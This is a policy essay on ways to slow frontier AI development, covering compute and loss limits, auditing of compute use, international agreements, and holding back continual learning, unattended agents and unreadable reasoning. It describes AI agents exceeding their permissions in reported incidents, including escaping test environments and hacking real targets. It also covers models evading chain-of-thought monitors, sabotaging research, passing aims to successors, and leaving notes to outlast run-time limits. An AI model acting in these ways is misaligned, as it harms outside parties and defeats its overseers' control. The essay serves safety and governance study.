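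The model-age rule therefore slows research most when AI is improving fastest. People who doubt that AI will greatly speed up its own development have less reason to oppose the rule, because if they are right, it will slow research very little.

In the group's projections, too, a nine-month rule allows faster progress than compute floors at lower levels of capability and slower progress at higher ones. This timing is better if late months are worth more than early ones. The group shows the size of the delay only in charts, but Gould and Bostock's runs of its model give a rough idea. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, or 2.6 days for each day of waiting, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days, or 2.1 for each day. If the ratio keeps falling as the wait gets longer, a nine-month wait would delay superintelligence by less than 19 months.

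The rule would also change who gets a new model first. Anthropic used Mythos internally for about four months before releasing it. Under a nine-month rule, a company could sell a new model long before its own researchers could use it, so the public would see what AI could do before it sped up research. The rule would also delay any opportunity for a model to sabotage research or give its successor its own aims.

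Inspectors would have to look at what a model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. The AI Futures Project expects this to work after some trial and error. Ideally, companies could still use new models for testing, monitoring and safety research, but each exception makes the rule harder to check. Anthropic's 14-day experiment is about a twentieth as long as the proposed wait, so it will test the procedure far better than the effect on progress.

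### Limits tied to assessed risk

Compute floors and model-age rules slow companies down whether or not going slower makes them safer. If a company catches a model trying to pass its own aims to the next model, slower research would help, but the company should first take the model out of use and find out what went wrong.

A risk limit would give an AI company a direct reason to make its work safer. The government would appoint several independent assessors with the same access as employees, and each would estimate the chance that the company's work over a coming period leads to an irreversible AI takeover. If the weighted average of their estimates exceeded the limit, the company would have to reduce the risk, for example by slowing its research, strengthening its monitoring, or switching to a less efficient kind of model whose reasoning people can read. A company with strong evidence that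 its work was safe could go faster.

This fits Amodei's argument in the November essay that the chance of an AI disaster depends on how carefully developers train models, how well they can look inside them, and whether they are willing or required to hold a model back.

The AI Futures Project admits that the risk limit in its example, about 1 percent per company per month, is enormous by ordinary standards. American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A 1 percent monthly risk, spread over about 730 hours, is nearly 14,000 times higher per hour, and the disaster would be far worse. The group still thinks companies might struggle to stay within the limit, because research could be moving so quickly that a training run produces a much more capable model than anyone expected.

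Nobody can yet reliably tell a monthly risk of half a percent from one of 2 percent. Aviation regulators can learn from millions of flights, but AI assessors would be estimating the risk of something that has never happened. METR's risk report on frontier companies gives no probabilities. Companies would press assessors for lower figures, and a government could press them to raise the figure for a company it disliked. Bias would be hard to prove. Assessors might also reward caution this month over alignment research that would take several years to help.

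The group calls a risk limit its best guess at the ideal system but says it needs the most preparation. A compute floor looks safer for a government acting in 2027, because it would apply the same percentages to every company and inspectors could check those percentages against records.

### A limit on pretraining loss

Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and to cross each limit only after reaching an agreed milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

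A loss of L means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of e^(−L). The loss figures below are for a sample of OpenAI's own code and come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

| Model or level | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
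| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% |

As methods improve, developers can build a stronger model with the same compute, so a fixed limit on the size of training runs restrains capability less and less. A limit on loss avoids this problem because loss measures the result of training, whether it came from more chips or better methods. One METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz thinks loss is a much better measure than compute for this reason, though he isn't sure it is exactly the right one for pacing.

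The delay from a loss limit depends on how fast loss would have fallen without it. At the rate Cotra, Denain and their colleague found for the period since February 2026, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about four and a half months. At the earlier rate, that would take nearly three years. A limit at 0.70 would stop developers much sooner if the recent acceleration is real. OpenAI may already have models below 0.76, so it could reach the limit sooner still.

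But nobody knows what level of loss is dangerous. In the table, GPT-4 and a model that does groundbreaking mathematics differ by only seven percentage points. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI development, remarks in Mowshowitz's post that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki himself acknowledges that loss is only weakly connected to practical tests of danger and that it is unclear how low loss can go. Larsen and colleagues think the dangerous level matters only for deciding when to impose a limit, and they would impose one now because they consider alignment and security already inadequate.

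Companies' figures also aren't directly comparable. If two models predict the same text equally well but one divides it into 10 percent fewer tokens, the same total error is spread over fewer tokens. A loss of 0.76 then becomes 0.84, more than halfway back to GPT-4's. This problem looks solvable, because scoring the error per character would remove that difference, and Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could easily make a test text for all the frontier companies.

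A more serious weakness is that loss doesn't measure anything a model learns after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 would look about equally advanced under a loss limit, although reinforcement learning made o3 far more capable. Mowshowitz says the measure misses "at least half the picture".

Kaplan responded to Pachocki in December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but has several objections to basing a limit on it. According to Lorica's summary, Kaplan argues that a limit on pretraining would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Companies could also use the wait to find better training methods, then apply them all once the limit rose.

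Larsen and colleagues would deal with the unused methods by also restricting research into pretraining. That would make the rule much stronger, but inspectors would have to examine research projects as well as finished models. They support Pachocki's proposal even without this addition, provided that an outside body judges whether companies comply, which his proposal doesn't include. Loss may be more useful as a shared warning signal than as the main limit. Every company already measures it, and outsiders who saw a sudden fall would know that a jump in capability was probably coming.

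### How auditors would check compute

Larsen and Dean's November proposal is the most detailed plan for checking a compute limit. Each company would keep a database of everything its chips do. For a research job, the database would record its owner, how long it ran, on which chips, what code and data it used, and which other jobs or AI agents it started. For a customer's request, it would record the account, the model, the amount of text, and whether the company would later train on the text. It would also store the conversation unless the customer's contract forbids this.

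The company would next convert hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-hours. AI systems and people would then sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Anything that improves capabilities at all counts as capabilities work, even if it also helps safety. That includes experiments on algorithms, preparing data, training stronger models, and any use of AI to help with these. The company would count idle chips separately. The example company's report would look like this:

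| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% |
| Serving customers, without training on the results | 19% |
| Serving customers, then training on the results | 2% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

The 66 percent figure for capabilities combines the first and third rows. In Larsen and Dean's example of a company under pacing, the capabilities figure falls to 20 percent and customers get 51 percent.

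Companies might publish such a report every two weeks, with an estimate of its error and short descriptions of about 30 projects from outside the capabilities category. The projects would be chosen at random, with larger ones more likely to be picked. If a company had misclassified a tenth of the compute outside the capabilities category, there would be a 96 percent chance that at least one of the 30 projects was misclassified. Readers could still fail to recognise it from the description, so an outside auditor would also check the report.

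Larsen and Dean admit that the basic method isn't strong enough to verify a real slowdown, because companies under a tight limit would have much more reason to misreport. They argue that further checks could hold the error to about 6 percent even under such a limit. That figure is a design target, since they haven't shown it by auditing a company that was trying to deceive them.

An error of 6 percent matters more when the limit is tight. If the 6 percent is a share of all the company's compute, a company that reported using 20 percent for capabilities might be using 26, which by Greenblatt's formula would make its research about 13 percent faster. A company that reported 5 percent might be using 11, which would make its research over 40 percent faster. The error would still leave most of the slowdown in place, but it could give a dishonest company a real advantage over an honest one.

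Classifying work as safety or capabilities may cause more disputes than measurement does. A better way to understand a model's mistakes can also be a way to remove them, and every company will think some of its projects have been put in the wrong category. Westover and Sheffield prefer to count doubtful work as capabilities, which would take some compute away from honest safety teams.

False reports would also need to carry a penalty. Larsen and Dean would start by making the disclosure part of the safety framework that companies publish under SB 53, California's transparency law, and later move it into financial reports or a law with serious penalties. Executives who could be punished for a false figure would have reason to check their staff's numbers. The AI Futures Project thinks AI could do some of the auditing without exposing trade secrets, because an auditor can shut down the AI and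 erase its memory afterward.

AI companies can report how they divide their compute, at least roughly. Anthropic published its division for one week in July. An audited report every two weeks would show outsiders whether that week was typical, even if no law yet limited any of the shares.

### Commercial pressure and American law

Companies could adopt most of these rules voluntarily, but each company has a strong commercial reason to wait for the others. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that the industry shouldn't be trusted to regulate itself, however sincere Amodei may be. Anthropic was winning the race when he called for a slowdown. It was also preparing to go public and telling investors that it might one day compete for more than $30 trillion in revenue. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, and concludes from this that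 someone other than Amodei should set the pace.

Other critics see the proposals as a way for leading companies to keep out newcomers. One answer is to apply a rule only to frontier companies, leaving smaller rivals free to catch up. A loss limit would do this automatically, because a company whose models have a loss well above the limit can keep training. Compute floors would need an explicit exemption for small companies, because otherwise a start-up with no customers yet could hardly train a model.

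An investor cited by The AI Daily Brief would rather punish a company that releases an unsafe model than regulate the whole industry. Punishing releases wouldn't have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because it involved an internal model that OpenAI never meant to release.

So far, the federal government has relied on voluntary promises from companies. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord provides for internal controls, independent audits and oversight by company boards, and the White House was considering making it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super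 Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

The accord doesn't commit anyone to a slower pace, but it could still be useful. The companies agreed to develop common safety standards, and Altman has suggested discussing loss limits as part of that work. Independent auditors could also start checking how companies divide their compute.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. That makes strong AI legislation more likely, but Trump would have to sign it unless Congress had the votes to override a veto. Some of the proposed rules may not need a new law, though the AI Futures Project thinks an agency with the power to compel audits would probably need one. Amodei has pointed out that Congress can take years to act, but a nine-month rule would be most valuable just before AI could do research by itself.

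The government might also use these powers badly. The AI Daily Brief calls it naive to expect careful officials to debate the technical details, when American AI policy depends on a few political appointees and the president's mood. It also warns that the government doesn't give back power once it has it. These concerns are a good reason to leave officials little discretion, and perhaps to give the rules an expiry date, but a weaker reason to have no rules at all, because only governments can make agreements with other governments.

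The AI Futures Project wants to test the rules before anyone depends on them. It suggests trying a safety floor of 5 to 20 percent and choosing auditors in advance. Its members all support a moderate slowdown now, to learn how to run one. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who defended the staff letter, compares this to preparing for a storm with a 50 percent chance in the forecast.

### Would China wait?

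The most common objection to slowing American AI is that China would overtake it. According to The AI Daily Brief, technology policy analyst Adam Thierer argues that global rules on the pace of AI development would restrain American companies but not China, and would leave the United States more vulnerable.

The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely, because its progress depends partly on theirs. A domestic slowdown can therefore provide about a year at most before the United States loses its lead, unless China slows down too.

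The government could use up that year in 12 months by halting American progress completely, or in roughly 24 by halving its speed, and the total delay would be about the same. If Chinese companies depend on American work less than the group thinks, the limit could be closer to the present lead of four to eight months. The United States could speed up again if China came too close, but only if officials knew how capable Chinese models were, including unreleased ones.

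A slowdown might even protect the American lead. With security as weak as it is now, China might steal superhuman AI almost as soon as an American company built it. Slowing model development while improving security could leave the United States further ahead when superhuman AI arrives. That depends on companies using the time to improve security, which Anthropic gave as one of its reasons for the six-week delay.

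China might also choose to slow down for its own safety, but there is little evidence either way. The day before the staff letter came out, China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of "AI hegemonism" over threatened sanctions. Relations had improved somewhat by November, when Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed that some joint guardrails were needed, but gave no details. Neither government announced a limit on training, compute or automated research.

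### What an international agreement could add

The AI Futures Project estimates that an international agreement could buy years and potentially decades, because no rival outside it would be close behind. Hiscott and Hendrycks say a public campaign called Team Human is demanding such an agreement. With more time, governments could also set up the harder systems, such as risk limits, and correct them as they learned.

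The parties would need much stronger checks than one country needs for its own companies. A government has more resources than a company for hiding a project, and it controls the land under the data centres. Inspectors might need devices on a data centre's network that show how its chips communicate, or hardware changes that let it run models but not train them. Both sides would probably also have to reveal more of their research than an American rule would require, and neither may want to.

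Countries would also have to know where the chips are. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The difference between those figures would be enough for five simultaneous training runs the size of Grok 4's. A country could not safely agree to a long halt without a more precise count, although a small hidden project would still lack most of the compute that a frontier company uses for research.

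A long agreement would also build up a large overhang. To discourage anyone from breaking the agreement to use it, the AI Futures Project has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction". This threat might make an agreement more stable, but it would also give each side reason to fear an attack on data centres that serve ordinary customers.

Preparation would make an agreement much less disruptive. If governments suddenly decided to stop and could not reliably check each other, the AI Futures Project thinks they might have to shut down most of their AI chips temporarily. With inspection equipment already in place, those chips could keep serving hospitals, businesses and other users while training stayed within the agreed limits.

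## Leaving particular abilities undeveloped

Limits on compute, loss or the age of models slow every ability. Developers could instead let AI improve in general but hold back one ability that makes models harder to test or supervise. This might not delay dangerous capabilities by much, but it would let safety researchers get more done before those capabilities arrive. The usual candidates are continual learning, working unattended for long periods, and reasoning that people can't read.

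### Four ways to hold back an ability

A company able to develop a model that keeps learning from its users might decide not to research the method, not to publish it, not to release a model that uses it, or not to use such a model for its own work. In public debate, people tend to lump these decisions together as "don't build it", but they have very different effects.

If nobody researches the method, nobody can steal or misuse it, but safety researchers can't find out how it goes wrong. A company that researches the method and keeps it secret slows its rivals but can still use it freely. Refusing to release the model protects customers but doesn't prevent accidents with internal models, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. A ban on internal use keeps a poorly tested model away from the company's research and computers, but by itself it would still let the company sell the model.

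A company could study a model that keeps learning in sealed tests, publish its faults but not the method, and neither sell it nor put it to work. For an ability that rivals will probably discover anyway, this seems better than leaving it unstudied. But studying the ability could also speed up its development. *angles of attack for continual learning safety*, a forum post that proposes research projects, cites the release of OpenAI's o1 as a mixed case. The release led the industry to build models that reason in readable text, but it probably also accelerated progress.

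### How continual learning would outdate safety tests

Today a tester examines one set of weights, and customers use that set until the developer releases another. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical programming assistant whose weights keep changing. Before release, it refuses to write malicious software and gives only limited help, with warnings, on exploiting known security flaws. Some users it refuses reply that they are security professionals, and most of them are telling the truth. If the assistant learns from user satisfaction, it learns that people who object usually deserve help, and after thousands of conversations it refuses much less often. The test report then no longer describes the model people are using, even though nobody has attacked it.

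Retesting a model after every update would be expensive. A thousand companies, each with a copy that updated every night, would produce 30,000 new sets of weights a month. The researcher Stephanie Chan warned in the *CoLLAS 2025 keynote* (2025) that current tests cost too much to repeat continually. A model tested that often might also learn to pass the tests rather than to behave well. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) calls the loss of certification, not computing time, the main drawback of learning after release, because every benchmark report, safety review and outside approval applies to one exact set of weights.

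Long memories cause a similar problem even if the weights stay frozen. Testers can run a new model through thousands of invented situations, but an agent that has worked somewhere for months remembers a long chain of connected events. According to another forum post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, testers could invent a memory of the same size but would struggle to reproduce such a chain.

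Learning on the job might also change what a model tries to do. The same post compares this to employees who are rewarded for billable hours and may become less honest about how they spend their time. Developers can remove training tasks that teach bad habits, but tasks on the job come from customers who want results, and nobody has chosen them with the model's character in mind.

If copies of a model share their memories or updates, a fault in one can spread to the others. A model that wanted lasting influence would have a reason to pass that aim on, so such aims might spread more readily than harmless ones. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* says that dozens or hundreds of researchers study how scheming could arise in training, but its author knew of no frontier company that had mentioned this kind of spread in its safety policy or research.

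No one has seen a frontier model go wrong in this way. The nearest evidence comes from small, older models. *SafeAnchor* (2026) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on several subjects in turn, using ordinary adapters. The model's safety score fell by 47.8 points, from about 91 to about 44, although nobody was trying to make it less safe. Mixing safety examples into the training kept the score at about 65. A method that protects the parts of the weights most important to safety kept it at about 85 and lowered performance on the new subjects by at most 1.3 points. So engineers may be able to prevent most of the damage.

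### Could a learning model be safer?

A frozen model keeps its faults until the developer releases a new version or works around them by changing its standing instructions. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out, alongside its warnings, that a model that learns could be corrected the day someone notices a fault. It adds that an agent that remembered its past actions well could explain them better, if it was honest, and that supervisors could read its memories if it kept them as text. A commenter on the post hopes that an agent and its overseer could learn together, so that the overseer keeps up as the agent finds new ways to exploit the overseer's biases.

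Quick corrections help only if each one leaves the others intact. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) trained Llama-2-7B to reduce toxic language, then bias, then harmful answers. None of the methods it compared preserved all the earlier corrections while adding new ones. That model was also small, and the result is hard to reconcile with *SafeAnchor*'s better one. Still, a developer who fixes a fault every day would have to show that each new fix hadn't undone earlier ones.

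Safety researchers disagree more about how models should learn after release than about whether they should. Both forum posts favour agents that write their lessons down as text, which people can read, edit or delete. Lessons stored in weights are harder to find and remove. However, an agent could copy its whole text memory to another machine as easily as any other file, without stealing the weights. Text still looks much safer on balance, and the customer-service experiments showed that notes already provide a good part of the benefit of learning after release.

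Notes may not be enough for the hardest work. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher whom both posts cite, argues that an AI could not invent whole new fields of knowledge without changing its weights. If he is right, AI developers doing research have the most reason to use a model that learns opaquely. According to *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, developers could plausibly keep such models mostly internal and sell tested snapshots of them. The public would then get frozen models, while the riskiest version would work on the next generation of AI inside the company, where a promise about releases would not cover it.

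Governments could limit how far a model may drift from its tested version and require a log of everything it learns. The Oxford group suggests both, along with separating the parts of a model that learn from the parts that keep it safe, but says none of these ideas is fully developed. Drift is hard to define because reinforcement learning changes a model's weights only slightly but can change its behaviour a great deal, so a limit on the size of weight changes could miss the ones that matter. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) suggests monitoring models after release, but notes that much depends on which form of continual learning developers adopt.

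### Limits on unattended work

Developers can't really leave the ability to do long tasks undeveloped while improving everything else, because nearly every general improvement also lengthens the tasks that agents can finish. Developers can only restrict how long agents work alone, what agents can access and what information agents keep afterwards.

There were plenty of reasons to do so in 2026. *Suspicious Minds* (Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter, 2026) lists several incidents besides the one at Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents attacked the software service RubyGems in May. Anthropic's agents ran commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a real police department. Google's Gemini broke out of a testing company's environment and hacked several businesses.

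A run-time limit would stop an agent after a set period, such as eight hours, until someone approved more time. This is simple, but weak by itself. Agents work so much faster than people that they could do a week of human work in eight hours. An agent could also leave notes for a successor so that it could continue the work. Preventing this requires wiping or checking the notes, which removes useful lessons as well as dangerous plans.

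Requiring a person to be present reduces output even more. If an agent may run only while someone is watching, and people watch for 40 of the 168 hours in a week, it does less than a quarter of the work it could. Hiring people for night shifts would recover the lost hours but make supervision over four times as expensive, so most companies will prefer to have one AI watch another.

Restricting an agent's permissions sacrifices less usefulness than leaving an ability undeveloped, because an agent that tidies spreadsheets doesn't need the internet or anyone's passwords. The loss is greater when the task depends on the restricted access. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes an example. The institute had let agents use the internet during hacking tests because real attackers have it, and in a small number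 of runs the agents took sustained action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. By 1 October it could resume most of its testing.

The institute doesn't sell agents, so it lost no customers by pausing. Developers have mostly restricted what agents do, not how long they work. Anthropic's live monitoring blocks some actions, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, includes tests of whether Astra respects automatic reviews and warnings. Clear examples of a leading developer capping run time or persistent memory for safety are hard to find, and longer unattended work is one of the main things these companies sell.

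### Why models reason in text

Readable reasoning is different because models already have it, so developers would only have to preserve it. Before answering a hard question, a reasoning model writes out its working, called a chain of thought. A monitor, usually another AI, can read this text and flag any mention of cheating or sabotage.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* why a model's reasoning appears in text at all. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all frontier models, information moves only upward through the layers within a single step. To continue reasoning beyond the top layer, the model has to produce a token and read it back in at the bottom.

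Without writing anything, a model with 100 layers can carry out at most 100 operations that each depend on the one before. If it writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, it can chain together up to 100,000 such operations, but the chain has to pass through the text about 1,000 times. For sufficiently hard tasks, the model therefore needs the text as working memory. People can usually understand this text because the model learned to write from human language.

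Training also helps keep the text candid. Developers usually reward a reasoning model only for its final answer, so training puts little pressure on the working to look good. Korbak and colleagues report that misbehaving models often wrote things like "Let's hack". Hashim (2026) reports in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that OpenAI said in 2025 that reading chains of thought had helped it catch misaligned behaviour while training a new model. Many people have argued that better monitoring of chains of thought could have stopped the attack on Hugging Face much sooner.

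A model can do some of its reasoning without writing it down, and some harmful acts need hardly any reasoning, so written reasoning that looks harmless is weak evidence that the model is safe. A written plan to cheat is still strong evidence that something is wrong.

### How models could stop reasoning in text

Developers could lose readable reasoning by accident. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers doesn't reward a model for reasoning in clear English, so its reasoning could drift into shorthand that people can't read as developers do more of this training. Rewarding reasoning that looks safe may be worse, since the model could learn to leave out evidence of misbehavior. Even using a monitor's findings to fix training tasks could make the reasoning less revealing, because over many rounds developers might end up keeping the models whose cheating the monitor missed.

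A new design could end readable reasoning more directly. Some researchers have built models that pass lists of numbers from one step to the next instead of words. Others use recurrent depth, in which information goes through the same layers several times before the model writes a token. If the 100-layer model runs its layers twice, it can do 200 dependent operations between tokens. Running them a hundred times would allow 10,000, enough to solve many problems without any written working. Continual learning could also end readable reasoning if it took the form of an opaque memory, because an agent that stored and retrieved its thoughts without writing them out could reason privately for any length of time.

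### What Korbak and colleagues asked for

The 2025 paper had authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including OpenAI's Pachocki. It asked developers to find good ways of measuring how well monitors can follow a model's reasoning, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. For example, a developer might go back to an earlier version of a model if its reasoning became harder to read during training. The paper also asked developers to explain any decision to release a model whose design makes its reasoning unreadable.

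Korbak and colleagues did not ask for a ban. They thought that training a model's reasoning directly might improve its alignment enough to justify a small loss of readability, and that an unconditional promise could rule out such methods. A few months later, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposed a test that is easy to run, in which any capable language model scores how readable and complete another model's reasoning is.

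OpenAI's record since then is mixed. The Astra system card, published in September 2026, has almost 30 pages on monitorability, covering ordinary conditions, attempts to evade monitors, and an outside evaluation by the UK institute. This is much of the reporting recommended in the paper. But The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* had reported that month that Astra used recurrent depth. Greenblatt, also an author of the paper, said that if this was true it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date."

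Pachocki didn't deny that OpenAI was using recurrence, but replied that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, so it would still have to write down much of its reasoning. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) reports his assurance that the company is committed to keeping that reasoning interpretable. In the example above, a model with twice the depth still needs text for hard problems, so Greenblatt's verdict looks too strong for Astra alone. His worry makes more sense for later models, because recurrence gets more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model, and a factor of two isn't a natural stopping point.

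A public limit on depth could provide a stopping point. It would be easier to check than most safety promises, because an auditor could work out the depth from the model's design. According to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026), reports on monitorability under the EU's code of practice already go to the EU's AI Office. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AI Security Institute, 2026) finds that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

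### Which restraint could last?

| Ability held back | Commercial cost | Could outsiders detect a breach? | Could a rival supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continual learning through changing weights | Modest while notes work nearly as well, very large if they don't | Probably in a released model, hardly at all inside a company | Not until someone finds a good method, then perhaps within months |
| Long unattended work | High, because customers already pay for it | Partly in products, only from records inside a company | Almost at once, by removing its own limits |
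| Reasoning that people can't read | Small so far, but growing if deeper hidden reasoning works well | Yes, with access to the design or to tests of reasoning without text | Fairly easily, since researchers have published the basic methods |

Readable reasoning looks like the best place to start. Developers use the text to find faults in their own products, so even a company that cares little about safety has a reason to keep it. Companies could also come to have a reason to keep text memories, if they build enough software around them before a good alternative appears.

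The AI Futures Project imagines companies agreeing to use algorithms that are safer but ten times less efficient. A company whose compute grew fourfold a year would need about 20 months to make up for the lost efficiency. No company could accept that delay alone while its rivals are only a few months behind, so giving up that much efficiency would require a rule that covers all of them.

### Lessons from biology

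The best-known precedent is the pause on recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. In July 1974 eleven scientists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. About 140 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the risk. For some experiments, researchers would use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them as experience suggested the dangers were smaller than people had feared.

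Asilomar led to a safer form of recombinant DNA research that used weakened bacteria. Letting AI agents learn through notes that people can delete would be a similar compromise. However, American biologists depended on public grants, which gave the government an easy way to enforce the guidelines, and they built their careers by publishing their work. AI companies get their money from investors and customers and keep their best methods secret. The pause in biology also came before there was much of an industry to oppose it, since Genentech, the first big company based on recombinant DNA, wasn't founded until 1976. And an AI agent might learn how its containment works, which a weakened bacterium can't do.

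A more recent case is mirror bacteria, which nobody can yet make. Their molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life, and the bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to create such organisms themselves, asked researchers not to try and funders not to pay for it. Success still seemed at least a decade away. Few businesses needed mirror bacteria, and chemists could go on making useful mirror-image molecules without them. Restraint in AI would require similarly little sacrifice only while text notes and readable reasoning work nearly as well as the alternatives.
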